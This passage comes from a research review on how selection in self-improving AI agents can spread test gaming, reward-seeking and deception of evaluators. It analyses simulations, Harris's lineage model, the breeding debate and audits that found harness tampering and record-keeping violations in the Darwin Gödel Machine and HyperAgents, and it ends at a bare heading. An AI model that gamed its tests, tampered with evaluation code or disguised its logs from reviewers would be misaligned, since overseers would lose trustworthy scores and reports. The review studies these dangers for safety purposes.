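The starting figure is therefore 24.2%, half of which comes from the neutral cluster. It lies between 22% and 27% for standard deviations from 0.2 to 1, with the benign cluster making up either 45% or a third of beliefs.

So deceptive beliefs became roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as common, not three times. The increase is probably real, since the average of 50 runs has a standard error of only about one percentage point. For a 50% deceptive cluster, the same assumptions give a starting share between 39% and 57%, so the final 55.3% could be a substantial rise or a slight fall.

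A modest change makes sense because the benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal. Beliefs in both clusters are more likely to pass the test than neutral ones, but the test doesn't separate benign from deceptive, so the pass ratio between those two clusters is effectively 1. The average true value reached zero when the deceptive cluster made up 30% of beliefs and the three clusters were roughly equal in size.

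### Mutation and changing tests

At level 3, children can swap some of their beliefs for random ones from the pool. This mutation gives selection new variation to act on. At β = 15, the average final test score was 0.698 without mutation and 0.962 with it, an increase of 38%. True value, which the test was supposed to measure, did not rise with the scores. With mutation, average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15.

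Eicher also tried questions that activated similar beliefs together. This made little difference on its own, with a final score of 0.712, but combined with mutation it raised the score to 0.992. Eicher suggests that beliefs with a weak signal can spread alongside beliefs with a strong one, much as useless code spreads alongside a useful edit.

Level 4 compares six scenarios with a baseline in which neither tests nor evaluators change. In one, adding test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs left scores about the same and lowered true value by 0.060. In another, the evaluator slowly improved, which the simulation represents by raising the correlation between signal and value. This reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test score by 0.101. Eicher calls that trade "economically destructive", but a lower score isn't necessarily a loss. If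 a test stops giving credit for deceptive beliefs, a population full of them should score lower. Showing that value was lost would require a fixed outside measure of usefulness.

The best results came from combining better evaluators, changing tests and mutation. Deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points, true value rose by 0.122, and the score stayed about the same. Mutation's inclusion is surprising, since at level 3 it raised scores without improving true value. It probably helps here because a better test can select better beliefs only if the population contains them.

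Eicher concludes that no single measure in the simulation was enough, which is correct. But no scenario combined just two of the three measures, so the results don't show that all three are necessary. Better evaluators and mutation might have done as well without the changing tests. Eicher also lists fitness (the test score) among the combined scenario's significant improvements, but the paper's statistical test found no significant change in it (a difference of −0.006, adjusted p-value 0.554).

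The model also makes some strong assumptions. Beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and Eicher chooses the value of ρ. For a real population of agents, somebody would have to measure the equivalent of ρ, and it might change as the agents evolve.

### Forecasting selection in real models

An experimenter measured a quantity like ρ in two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and used it to forecast where selection would lead. The experimenter first trained the models either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. A score from 0 to 1 recorded how strongly a model showed the trait, which the experimenter called its value. For insecure code, the score came from the model's answers to questions about its coding habits.

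Each model then wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative, and the two answers the judge preferred became training data. After training, the experimenter measured the trait again on separate prompts and began the next round. The answers act as variants here, and training on the chosen ones takes the place of reproduction.

Two measurements give the forecast. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers to a prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. The predicted selection differential is

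average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score 0.15 higher than the whole set. A model at 0.40 would then move to about 0.55 if training passes on the whole difference.

This is the correlated response again, with the judge's preference as the selected score. In general, the product also includes a factor for how selective the filter is, measured in standard deviations. For the best two of six draws from a normal distribution, that factor is about 0.95, close enough to 1 that the experimenter could leave it out. A loop that kept only the best of a hundred variants would need a factor of about 2.5.

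Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differential. The experimenter used the average of the kept answers to predict the trait after training. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change, so inheritance in these loops was fairly faithful.

The longer forecasts are more impressive. The method predicted a run's final value from the first round's measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error rose from 0.100 one round ahead to only 0.130 four rounds ahead. The runs' values changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

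The experimenter also added random noise to the simulation to account for the limited number of measured answers, the judge's choices and the training. The final values of the simulated runs then varied about as much as those of the real runs, with standard deviations of 0.387 and 0.370. The model's 80% prediction bands contained 89% of the real final values, so they were somewhat too wide.

Two one-off experiments each changed one term of the product directly. In the first, a model's answers had become so similar that its value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original, untrained model restored the spread, and the judge's choices could change the value again. In the second, the experimenter replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1. A run that had climbed near the top of the scale then began to fall.

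Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. A judge's preferences may correlate with a trait among one set of answers but not among another, and training keeps changing the answers. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, these changes in agreement were enough to send some values up and others down. A forecast that assumes agreement stays at its first-round level can't predict this split.

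The same problem would affect an engineer who measured the covariance between gaming and score once and relied on it for forty generations. Suppose the best variants at the start are honest, so the covariance is slightly negative. If a rewrite then produces a trick that works on most tasks, the covariance may become positive even though the test hasn't changed. Measuring it again every few generations would show the change only if the engineer could identify gaming without relying on the test.

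A judge that changes along with the model makes the outcome even harder to predict. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards from 0 to 9 that it assigned to its own answers. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two versions of the question about the reward, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some models' outputs included claims of having feelings, and one output called the model's own answer "complete and well-structured" and gave it "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the runs don't separate the effect of self-judging from other sources of randomness.

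The experiments with spread and agreement are also limited because they used small models and short loops, and measured risk preference and self-description instead of cheating on tests. The training step copied chosen answers directly, which is a simpler form of inheritance than most reinforcement learning uses.

### What carries over from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that attempts that earn high rewards become more likely. The attempts a model might make resemble a population, and their probabilities resemble shares of that population, although no attempt dies or reproduces. Conversely, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as learning, in which a population gains information about its environment. They prove that this gain can't exceed the population's "regret",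 a measure of how much growth it loses by adapting gradually instead of being well adapted from the start. For self-modifying agents, the environment is the filter, so the population learns what the filter rewards, whether or not that is the intended property.

The mathematics of the two processes is similar but not identical. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability of a single attempt changes during training. In simplified form,

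change in probability ≈ learning rate × current probability × push + noise

Without the push, this would mean only that common attempts change more than rare ones. The push on an attempt adds up contributions from all the attempts the model might make. Each contribution depends on how probable the contributing attempt is, how much better than expected its reward was, and how strongly learning from it affects the attempt being pushed. The result has the form of the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in which types with above-average fitness increase in proportion to their current share.

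Adding up these changes over every attempt that shows a trait splits the trait's growth into two parts. One part comes from training on attempts that show the trait. If attempts that look up the answers earn high rewards, looking up answers becomes more likely. The other part is spillover from training on attempts that don't show it. For example, rewarding short, confident answers might make a model less likely to check its work, even on tasks where it always checked before.

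*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can identify and address the pressure behind a misaligned trait. Most earlier arguments about how traits spread in training were qualitative, including the essays on fitness-seeking behind the case for a high w. Apollo Research reports that the framework held up in empirical tests across different training pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

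A toy model in an earlier post, *Physics of RL*, gives one mechanism for that prediction. It sorts attempts into those that reason about how to get reward and those that don't. If p is the chance of the first kind, r₁ its average reward and r₀ the average reward of the second kind, then

expected reward = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

Suppose reward-seeking is rare at first but earns more reward. Training makes it more common while also improving the ordinary skills behind r₀. If those skills catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, its advantage disappears and it may never take over. More variety in the training tasks can change this outcome. In the version with the clearest result, reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers well to others, while ordinary skills hardly transfer at all, so adding environments speeds up reward-seeking much more than it speeds up each skill. The rarer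 reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs to take over. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking. If general skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, variety gives reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

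Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The failed replication suggests that reward-seeking isn't an automatic consequence of this kind of training, but it doesn't overturn the first result, because the two models differ in many ways.

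The argument about variety seems to apply to harnesses as well, for a simpler reason. Suppose a benchmark has ten kinds of task that count equally. An edit that improves performance on one kind by 30 points adds 3 points to the total. An instruction to find out how each task is scored might add 5 points on every kind, and so 5 to the total. If the benchmark had only the kind of task that the specialised edit improves, that edit would add 30 points and the instruction would add 5. A better file editor that added 5 points on every kind would do just as well as the instruction, so a varied benchmark favours edits that work broadly, whether or not they are honest.

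Spillover applies less well to agents with frozen models. When one variant succeeds, its rivals' code stays the same, so a trick can't become more common in other lineages just because the filter rewarded something similar. Systems that also train the model's weights, or copy edits between lineages, are closer to reinforcement learning in this respect.

Rare traits also spread differently under training than under filtering. In the toy model, if training follows the slope of expected reward, the log odds of reward-seeking grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). For the same difference in reward, growth is about 250 times slower at p = 0.1% than at p = 50%, because the model rarely makes the attempts it would learn from. In a filtered population, each round multiplies the odds of gaming by w, however rare gamers are. A trick in one harness out of a thousand can therefore start to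 multiply in the first round, unless chance eliminates it.

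## When agents design their own successors

The calculations so far have mostly kept the gaming mutation rate u and the reversion rate v fixed. Fixed rates suit small, reversible mutations in DNA better than they suit code, because an agent writing its successor can replace most of the code in one step. The successor then writes the next version in its own way, so u, v and w may differ for every agent in the lineage. Harris calculates selection the same way but doesn't assume fixed rates.

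### A tree of programs

In Harris's model, the possible programs form an infinite tree. The first program is the root, and the branches from each program lead to the successors it might write. No branch leads back to an earlier program. This is a reasonable simplification, because the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will practically never produce the same program twice.

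Two rules determine what happens on the tree. The successor rule gives the chance that a program writes each of its possible successors. Nobody chooses this rule, since it follows from the program's code and the computer that runs it. People do choose the fitness function, which is the amount of computing they give to each program's descendants. In each generation,

amount of a new program = amount of its parent × parent's fitness × chance that the parent writes it

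If fitness is proportional to the chance of passing a test, the same arithmetic applies to the model in which every program is either a gamer or a genuine variant.

These rules don't guarantee that fitness will rise. If each program can write only one successor, and every successor scores lower than its parent, there are no alternatives to select and the whole population gets worse. A fall in fitness can also be temporary. For example, two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had low scores.

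### The lineage exponent

A program's present fitness is therefore a poor predictor of how its descendants will do. Harris measures their long-run success with the lineage exponent. If a program starts with one unit of computing and its descendants have Z units after s generations, the exponent is the value that Z^(1/s) approaches as s grows. This is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, which equals the geometric mean of its average fitness over the generations. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 0.5 and 2 has an exponent of 1, although the ordinary average is 1.25.

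Some lineages have no single exponent. If fitness stays at 1 for a while, then at 2 for far longer, then at 1 for far longer still, and so on, the long-run growth factor keeps drifting between the two values. Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent in such cases to mark the range of the drift.

The takeover criterion compares two groups that together include every program, such as gamers and non-gamers. If the lower exponent of one group is above the upper exponent of the other, the first group's share approaches 100%. For example, if the first group eventually grows by at least 10% per generation and the second by at most 5%, the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit, by at least about 4.8% per generation.

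A group's exponent includes growth from members that arrive from the other group. In the model with fixed rates and v = 0, these arrivals matter when w is below the takeover threshold. They then make the gamer group grow at the same rate as the genuine one, so the two exponents are equal and the criterion doesn't apply. The gamer share settles at x*.

An agent with a better score can still lose. Suppose agent A has a fitness of 1.5, but later versions can't build on its code and always have a fitness of 1. Agent B has a fitness of only 0.9, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.1.

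| Generations | A's lineage | B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 38% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 52% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 79% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 96 | 98% |

Either agent could be the one gaming the tests. A might rely on a table of stored answers that offers nothing to improve, while B has a modest but real skill. Or A might be a good programmer with tangled code, while B has a general instruction to find out how each task is scored, and its descendants refine that instruction.

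A ceiling on scores makes it harder for a lineage that solves the real task to overtake one that games the tests. In the SpecBench run that produced a real C compiler and a lookup table, the table scored 97% on the visible tests. If fitness were proportional to the visible score and the table's descendants stayed at 97%, the real compiler's lineage could win only by averaging more than 97% in the long run. Even a perfect score would give it an advantage of only about 3% per generation.

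A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Each edit therefore either preserves or lowers a lineage's long-run potential. In one of Harris's examples, fitness starts at 1, the first edit raises or lowers it by 0.5, the second by 0.25, and so on. Fitness can approach 2 after a helpful first edit, but can never exceed 1 after a harmful one, even if every later edit is an improvement. The population share of the branch that began with the harmful edit falls towards zero, even though that branch may contain many agents that are fitter than their parents.

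### How well scores predict descendants' success

Researchers can check how an agent's descendants did by the end of a run, though not over an infinite future. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, did this for three systems that rewrite coding agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the similar Self-Improving Coding Agent, and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants.

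The first two systems judge an agent by its own benchmark performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the pooled pass rate of the agent's whole clade. After each run, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found the highest score among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely the system's measure of the agent correlated with that score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

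| System | Measure | 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own performance | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Agent's own performance | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pass rate of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

The clade's pass rate excludes the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the best descendant isn't used to predict itself. The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the clade measure's lead shrinks on SWE-bench (0.512, against 0.406 and 0.444 for the other two measures) but grows on Polyglot.

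Based on the squared correlations, an agent's own performance accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. This is partly because luck makes any single agent's score unreliable, while pooling a clade's results averages the luck out. The comparison is also flawed because each system grew its own tree, so the rows describe different agents, and because an agent with many descendants has more chances to have one with a high score.

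Better prediction led to somewhat better agents. After 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. Both runs started from an agent that solved 40%. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%.

Judging agents by their clades should reduce selection for luck, but it doesn't reduce selection for gaming, because an inherited trick raises the whole clade's scores. It could even favour such a trick more strongly than a single score would, because averaging out luck makes the trick's effect clearer.

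Some evidence suggests that the gains included real skill. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, excluding any tasks that were also in the first set. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. Memorised answers to the original tasks couldn't explain that gain, but a trick that works on both benchmarks could, such as looking for the fix in a project's version history.

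### When fitness must rise

Harris looks for conditions that would guarantee rising fitness. The weaker of the two is η-preservation, under which every program has at least a fixed chance η of writing a successor at least as fit as itself. This keeps the long-run geometric mean of average fitness at or above ηf*, where f* is the best reachable fitness. With η = 5%, this guaranteed minimum is only a twentieth of f*, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

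The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to leave a locked copy with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, η-locking makes the population's average fitness approach the best reachable value.

To see why, suppose that the best reachable fitness is 1 and η is 5%, and take a threshold of 0.98. Call the locked copies with fitness above 0.98 the locked group, and the rest of the population the remainder. Some reachable program has a fitness above 0.98, so its locked copies multiply by more than 0.98 in each generation. In the remainder, programs with fitness of 0.98 or less multiply by at most 0.98. Unlocked programs above 0.98 lose at least 5% of their offspring to the locked group, so each adds at most 0.95 programs to the remainder. The remainder therefore multiplies by at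 most 0.98, and by the takeover criterion the locked group ends up with nearly the whole population. The same argument works for any threshold between 0.95 and 1, however close to 1.

The drawback of this guarantee is that, in the long run, nearly all the computing goes to locked copies, which no longer change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers weaker protection, because an agent's children are always modified versions, never exact copies.

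The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring far outnumber the locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. If this keeps happening, a large part of the population can be useless in many generations. Unlike a benchmark percentage, the revenue an agent earns has no obvious upper limit.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to fitness rather than usefulness. Harris shows that if usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches that of programs with the best reachable fitness. If the highest-scoring programs are mostly lookup tables, locking preserves them. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, even a tiny remaining share of such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

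### Capability and deception

Harris then applies the theorem to AI systems that can gain fitness by deceiving their evaluators. The result depends on four premises:

1. Fitness is the sum of a reward for capability and a reward for deception.
2. Programs inherit the two traits independently. A deceptive parent is no more or less likely than an honest one to write a capable successor, and a capable parent is no more or less likely to write a deceptive one.
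3. Reachable fitness has an upper limit.
4. η-locking holds.

Under the first two premises, if some program can earn the full reward for capability and another can earn the full reward for deception, a third can earn both. The fittest programs are those that earn both. The last two premises imply that average fitness approaches the fitness of these programs. Since neither reward can exceed its maximum, the average of each must approach its maximum too.

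For example, suppose capability adds up to 0.7 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 0.3. A fully capable program then has a fitness of 0.7 if it is honest and 1 if it is fully deceptive. If locked copies of the two start out equally common, after ten generations there are fewer than three honest copies for every 100 deceptive ones.

The winning agents in this model are both skilled and deceptive. If the test is meant to select for coding skill, they count as genuine variants, and testing them on fresh coding tasks would not expose them. They count as gamers only if the test is also meant to select for honesty.

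Some of the premises could be weaker. Inheritance needn't be fully independent as long as the best combination stays reachable. The rewards also don't have to be additive. If they multiplied, for instance, the combination with the most of both traits would still have the highest fitness, as long as more of either trait always helped.

A trade-off between the traits has a larger effect, because it can put the corner out of reach. Suppose an agent has to divide its session between doing the task and making poor work look good. If each reward rises in proportion to the time spent, the reachable combinations lie on or below a straight line. If the first few minutes of either activity achieve the most, the boundary bulges outwards, here as a quarter-ellipse. With locking, the convergence theorem still applies, so the population ends up at the fittest reachable combination. The table shows the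 rewards for capability and deception at that point, with capability again worth up to 0.7.

| Trade-off | Deception worth up to 0.3 | Deception worth up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.80 |
| Straight line | 0.70 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 |
| Curve | 0.64 and 0.12 | 0.46 and 0.60 |

With a straight-line trade-off, selection eliminates deception when it is worth less than 0.7, and eliminates capability when deception is worth more. With the curved trade-off, some deception always remains, because a little of it barely reduces capability. The conclusion that evolution maximises both traits therefore depends on deception having little effect on capability. That may be true for a harness that adds one misleading line to its final report, but not for one that has to fake a working program.

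The reward for deception also has to be measured after evaluators check the programs. If they catch most deceptive programs and give those programs less computing, deception may lower fitness on balance. The theorem would then predict a population with no deceptive programs.

### Automated criteria

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated measures, such as benchmark scores, instead of human judgement. This would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, but not for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend.

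In the model, agents gain nothing by persuading people if no person's opinion affects fitness. But the same theorem applies if we replace the reward for deception with a reward for exploiting the scoring program. On the same premises, the population then approaches the maximum of both capability and exploitation. Automation therefore shifts selection from favouring deception to favouring exploitation of the scoring program. Researchers have already found tampering in systems with automated scores.

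The change could still be worthwhile, because an exploit in a harness leaves code that an engineer can find, while a population selected to deceive people may undermine the engineer's ability to find anything. But people rarely leave such a loop entirely alone. Zhang and colleagues, for example, read the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs for signs of cheating. If engineers delete every variant whose log looks suspicious, human judgement becomes part of the fitness function again, and variants with innocent-looking logs survive more often. Ignoring the logs would avoid selecting for concealment, but it would leave variants that obviously game the tests in the population.

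Language-model judges are a borderline case. They are automated, but a well-written excuse can influence them, and the same excuse may also work on a person. A program that runs code and compares its output with the correct answer fits Harris's suggestion much better.

The model leaves out several things real agents can do. Its programs don't communicate, and they don't change how they design successors in response to rivals or what people do. The tree also rules out merging code from two lineages, though the Mendel Gödel Machine's cross-lineage edits come close to this. Such edits could join a skill from one lineage with a trick from another, making the best combination easier to reach.

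### Natural selection or breeding?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks is the main proponent of using evolutionary theory to understand the character of AI systems, an approach that some philosophers doubt is very informative. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will subject AI systems to natural selection, which usually favours selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish because of its effect, whatever the motive, so an AI that people find hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that they can switch off easily. He also points out that people may adopt AI systems that only appear useful, which is close to the problem of agents that game tests. AI systems can inherit traits without being copied, since developers can imitate successful designs.

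In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction), even when people do all the selecting, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also met these conditions, but breeders favoured meek and obedient animals and got them. They think the prediction of selfishness applies to blind selection, in which nobody controls reproduction. They add that AI development is a poor match for typical biological evolution because designers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas across lineages.

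Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a case of breeding, because people chose its benchmarks and the benchmarks largely determine which agents have offspring. The essay responds to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who had described such systems as moving closer to uncontrolled evolution. Their main objection to the comparison with breeding is that farmers select for traits that don't affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may erode control (summarised in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

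Test-gaming spreads the same way whether or not the process counts as breeding. The odds rule requires only heritable differences in survival, so it applies regardless of who designed the test or what the designer wanted. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but an engineer who selects on a benchmark sees only the score, and so is in effect breeding for it.

Boudry writes that a truly Darwinian account of deception would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Deceptiveness would have to be heritable and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place. For gaming, v and w describe these two requirements, and lineage depth gives the number of generations. Boudry and Friederich also expect designers to notice deceptive traits and select against them before they build up. In effect, they predict that w will stay low. They may be right, but that depends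 on how well the tests catch gamers, which calling the process domestication doesn't settle.

The point about large changes is stronger. If every rewrite replaced so much code that 1 − v no longer exceeded u, gaming would not be heritable. With u = 30% and v = 70%, for example, either kind of parent would have a 30% chance of producing a gamer. Selection could still change the mix within one round, but the change would not carry over to the next generation. A trick that appears in one large leap can still spread as well as one that develops gradually, provided later versions inherit it.

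*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection by a human-made rule can change a trait that isn't part of the rule. In its experiment, 20 agents all received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Agents that went bankrupt left the population, and a model created each replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

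In one version of the market, agents started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for every token (word fragment) they wrote. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had also fallen, from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

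The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming to beat the market. The loss of accuracy came from which prompts survived. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, removing two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but the runs provide no evidence that rewriting alone makes agents less accurate.

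The experiment supports a narrow reply to the breeding argument, that people can write the rule and control all reproduction and still breed a trait they don't want. It doesn't show gaming or deception, since the market paid for any answer and the agents supplied one, and anyone who checked the answers would have noticed the decline. Nor does it support the larger claim that selection will make AI systems selfish. That would require selfish systems to have an advantage under the rules that developers and customers actually apply, and neither side of the dispute has measured whether they do.

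## What has been measured in self-improving agents

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that the variants best able to exploit a flawed test leave the most surviving descendants, until nearly the whole population exploits it. It adds that safety checks slow an agent down, so variants that drop them gain a further advantage. Under the odds rule, exploitation also spreads to nearly the whole population if w stays above 1. The survey does not measure this spread, however, and only experiments can establish whether w is above 1 in working systems.

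### What would show enrichment

Enrichment means that a filter makes gaming more common than rewriting alone would. A model that often writes gaming edits would produce many gamers even if selection were random, so finding many gamers doesn't show enrichment. A more direct test is to split all the children of one parent into those the filter selected and those it rejected, then count the gamers in each group. Siblings start from the same code, so a difference between the groups can't come from one having inherited more gaming than the other.

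Counting gamers alone can still mislead, because filters also remove plain failures. In the batch of 1,000, 9 of the 135 survivors were gamers (6.7%), compared with 1 of the 865 rejected variants (0.1%), yet w was exactly 1. To show that a filter favours gaming over skill, researchers must also identify the genuine variants and compare the two types' pass rates.

The difference also has to recur over several generations and runs. If 10% of rewrites added gaming and selection ignored it, a run with seven accepted rewrites would still have a 52% chance of accepting at least one gaming edit. Every later agent in that lineage might then carry the edit, so forty gaming descendants could all result from one edit. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that one agent passed the fault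 to another. The descendants may share a cause, such as the same underlying model. Ruling out a shared cause requires a record of where the fault entered and separate tests of the descendants.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, used a method that could meet this standard, although they studied a different trait. They measured how often language models lost particular pieces of an agent's code when rewriting it with selection switched off, then turned selection on and counted the losses in accepted rewrites. When the loop compared parent and child on only three games, the accepted rewrites had lost the code 29 times, compared with 30.2 expected from the rates without selection. This is a ratio of 0.96, so selection had almost no effect. With ten games per decision, the ratio fell to 0.14. If the trait were gaming, a ratio above 1 would show enrichment.

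Even with this method, the cause of a difference can be hard to identify. Most of the rewrites that deleted the code in the ten-game runs also broke the file it was in, so the loop seems to have rejected them mainly for the breakage. Similarly, a gaming edit could become more common because it was passed on alongside useful changes. The baseline can also shift. In real runs, one model lost the code less often than in the trials without selection, and another lost it more often (75% to 80% of the time, compared with 51% to 63%). The parents in a real run are mostly evolved agents, so researchers should measure the baseline on those parents too.

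A study of gaming would also need many accepted edits. Suppose 5% of proposed edits add gaming, and selection raises that share to 15% among accepted edits. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 50 accepted edits, even if the 5% were known exactly. No study of gaming in self-improving agents seems to have met this standard yet, but several provide part of the evidence.

### An audit of edits to harnesses

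The broadest evidence comes from the audit by Wang and colleagues, who looked for tampering in the published runs of five systems. Real edits have no labels, so they first built a test for the auditors. They had a language model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three of the systems. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke a rule. For example, both might change how the harness saves a score, with one saving a false value.

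Wang and colleagues then asked eight language models to find the tampered lines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3%, at about thirty times the cost. They chose Luna for the audit of real runs, with these results:

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
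|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No lineage data |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows. In HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its working files but doesn't evolve its own harness, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. The last column gives averages over each system's runs.

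Tampering in this audit is broader than gaming. It includes any edit that violates one of seven obligations, such as keeping complete records or crediting a result to the right source, whether or not the edit raises the agent's score. Nearly half of the findings in AFlow concerned the sources of results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest group (30%) concerned record-keeping. Some of these edits may have had no effect on selection, particularly since Zhang and colleagues kept the code that chooses parents outside the agents' reach. The findings in HyperAgents look closer to gaming, because 59% of them involved evaluation.

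The auditor, Luna, was also less reliable at explaining problems than at finding them. It identified the correct obligation for 46.0% of the tampered test edits, or about six in ten of those it found, so the breakdown by type is less certain than the total.

### False alarms and missed edits

The 6.3% false-positive rate applies to each edit, but the table reports the share of iterations with at least one finding. An iteration may contain many edits, and each is another chance for a false alarm. With ten harmless edits and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is

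1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 48%

With 15 harmless edits it is 62%, almost the share of iterations flagged in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The number of real cases therefore depends heavily on the size of a typical change. If each change in the Darwin Gödel Machine had ten edits, 1.18 findings per iteration would mean that Luna flagged 11.8% of edits. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

share of edits with tampering = (0.118 − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063) ≈ 8%

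That is 0.8 tampered edits per iteration. If each change had 20 edits, Luna would have flagged 5.9% of the edits. False alarms alone should produce more flags than that, so the estimate would drop to zero. The table is therefore consistent with tampering in most iterations or in hardly any.

Two things suggest that the real answer isn't zero. The harmless test edits were designed to resemble tampering, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, which should have shown them if it was nearly always wrong. The numbers would be more convincing if Wang and colleagues had estimated the false-positive rate for whole iterations, using real changes that human reviewers had judged clean.

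Differences between systems are also hard to interpret. When a system makes larger changes, the auditor has more chances to find tampering and to raise false alarms. AFlow's low rate could mean that its edits are less prone to tampering, or that it makes fewer of them at a time.

### What accumulation along a lineage shows

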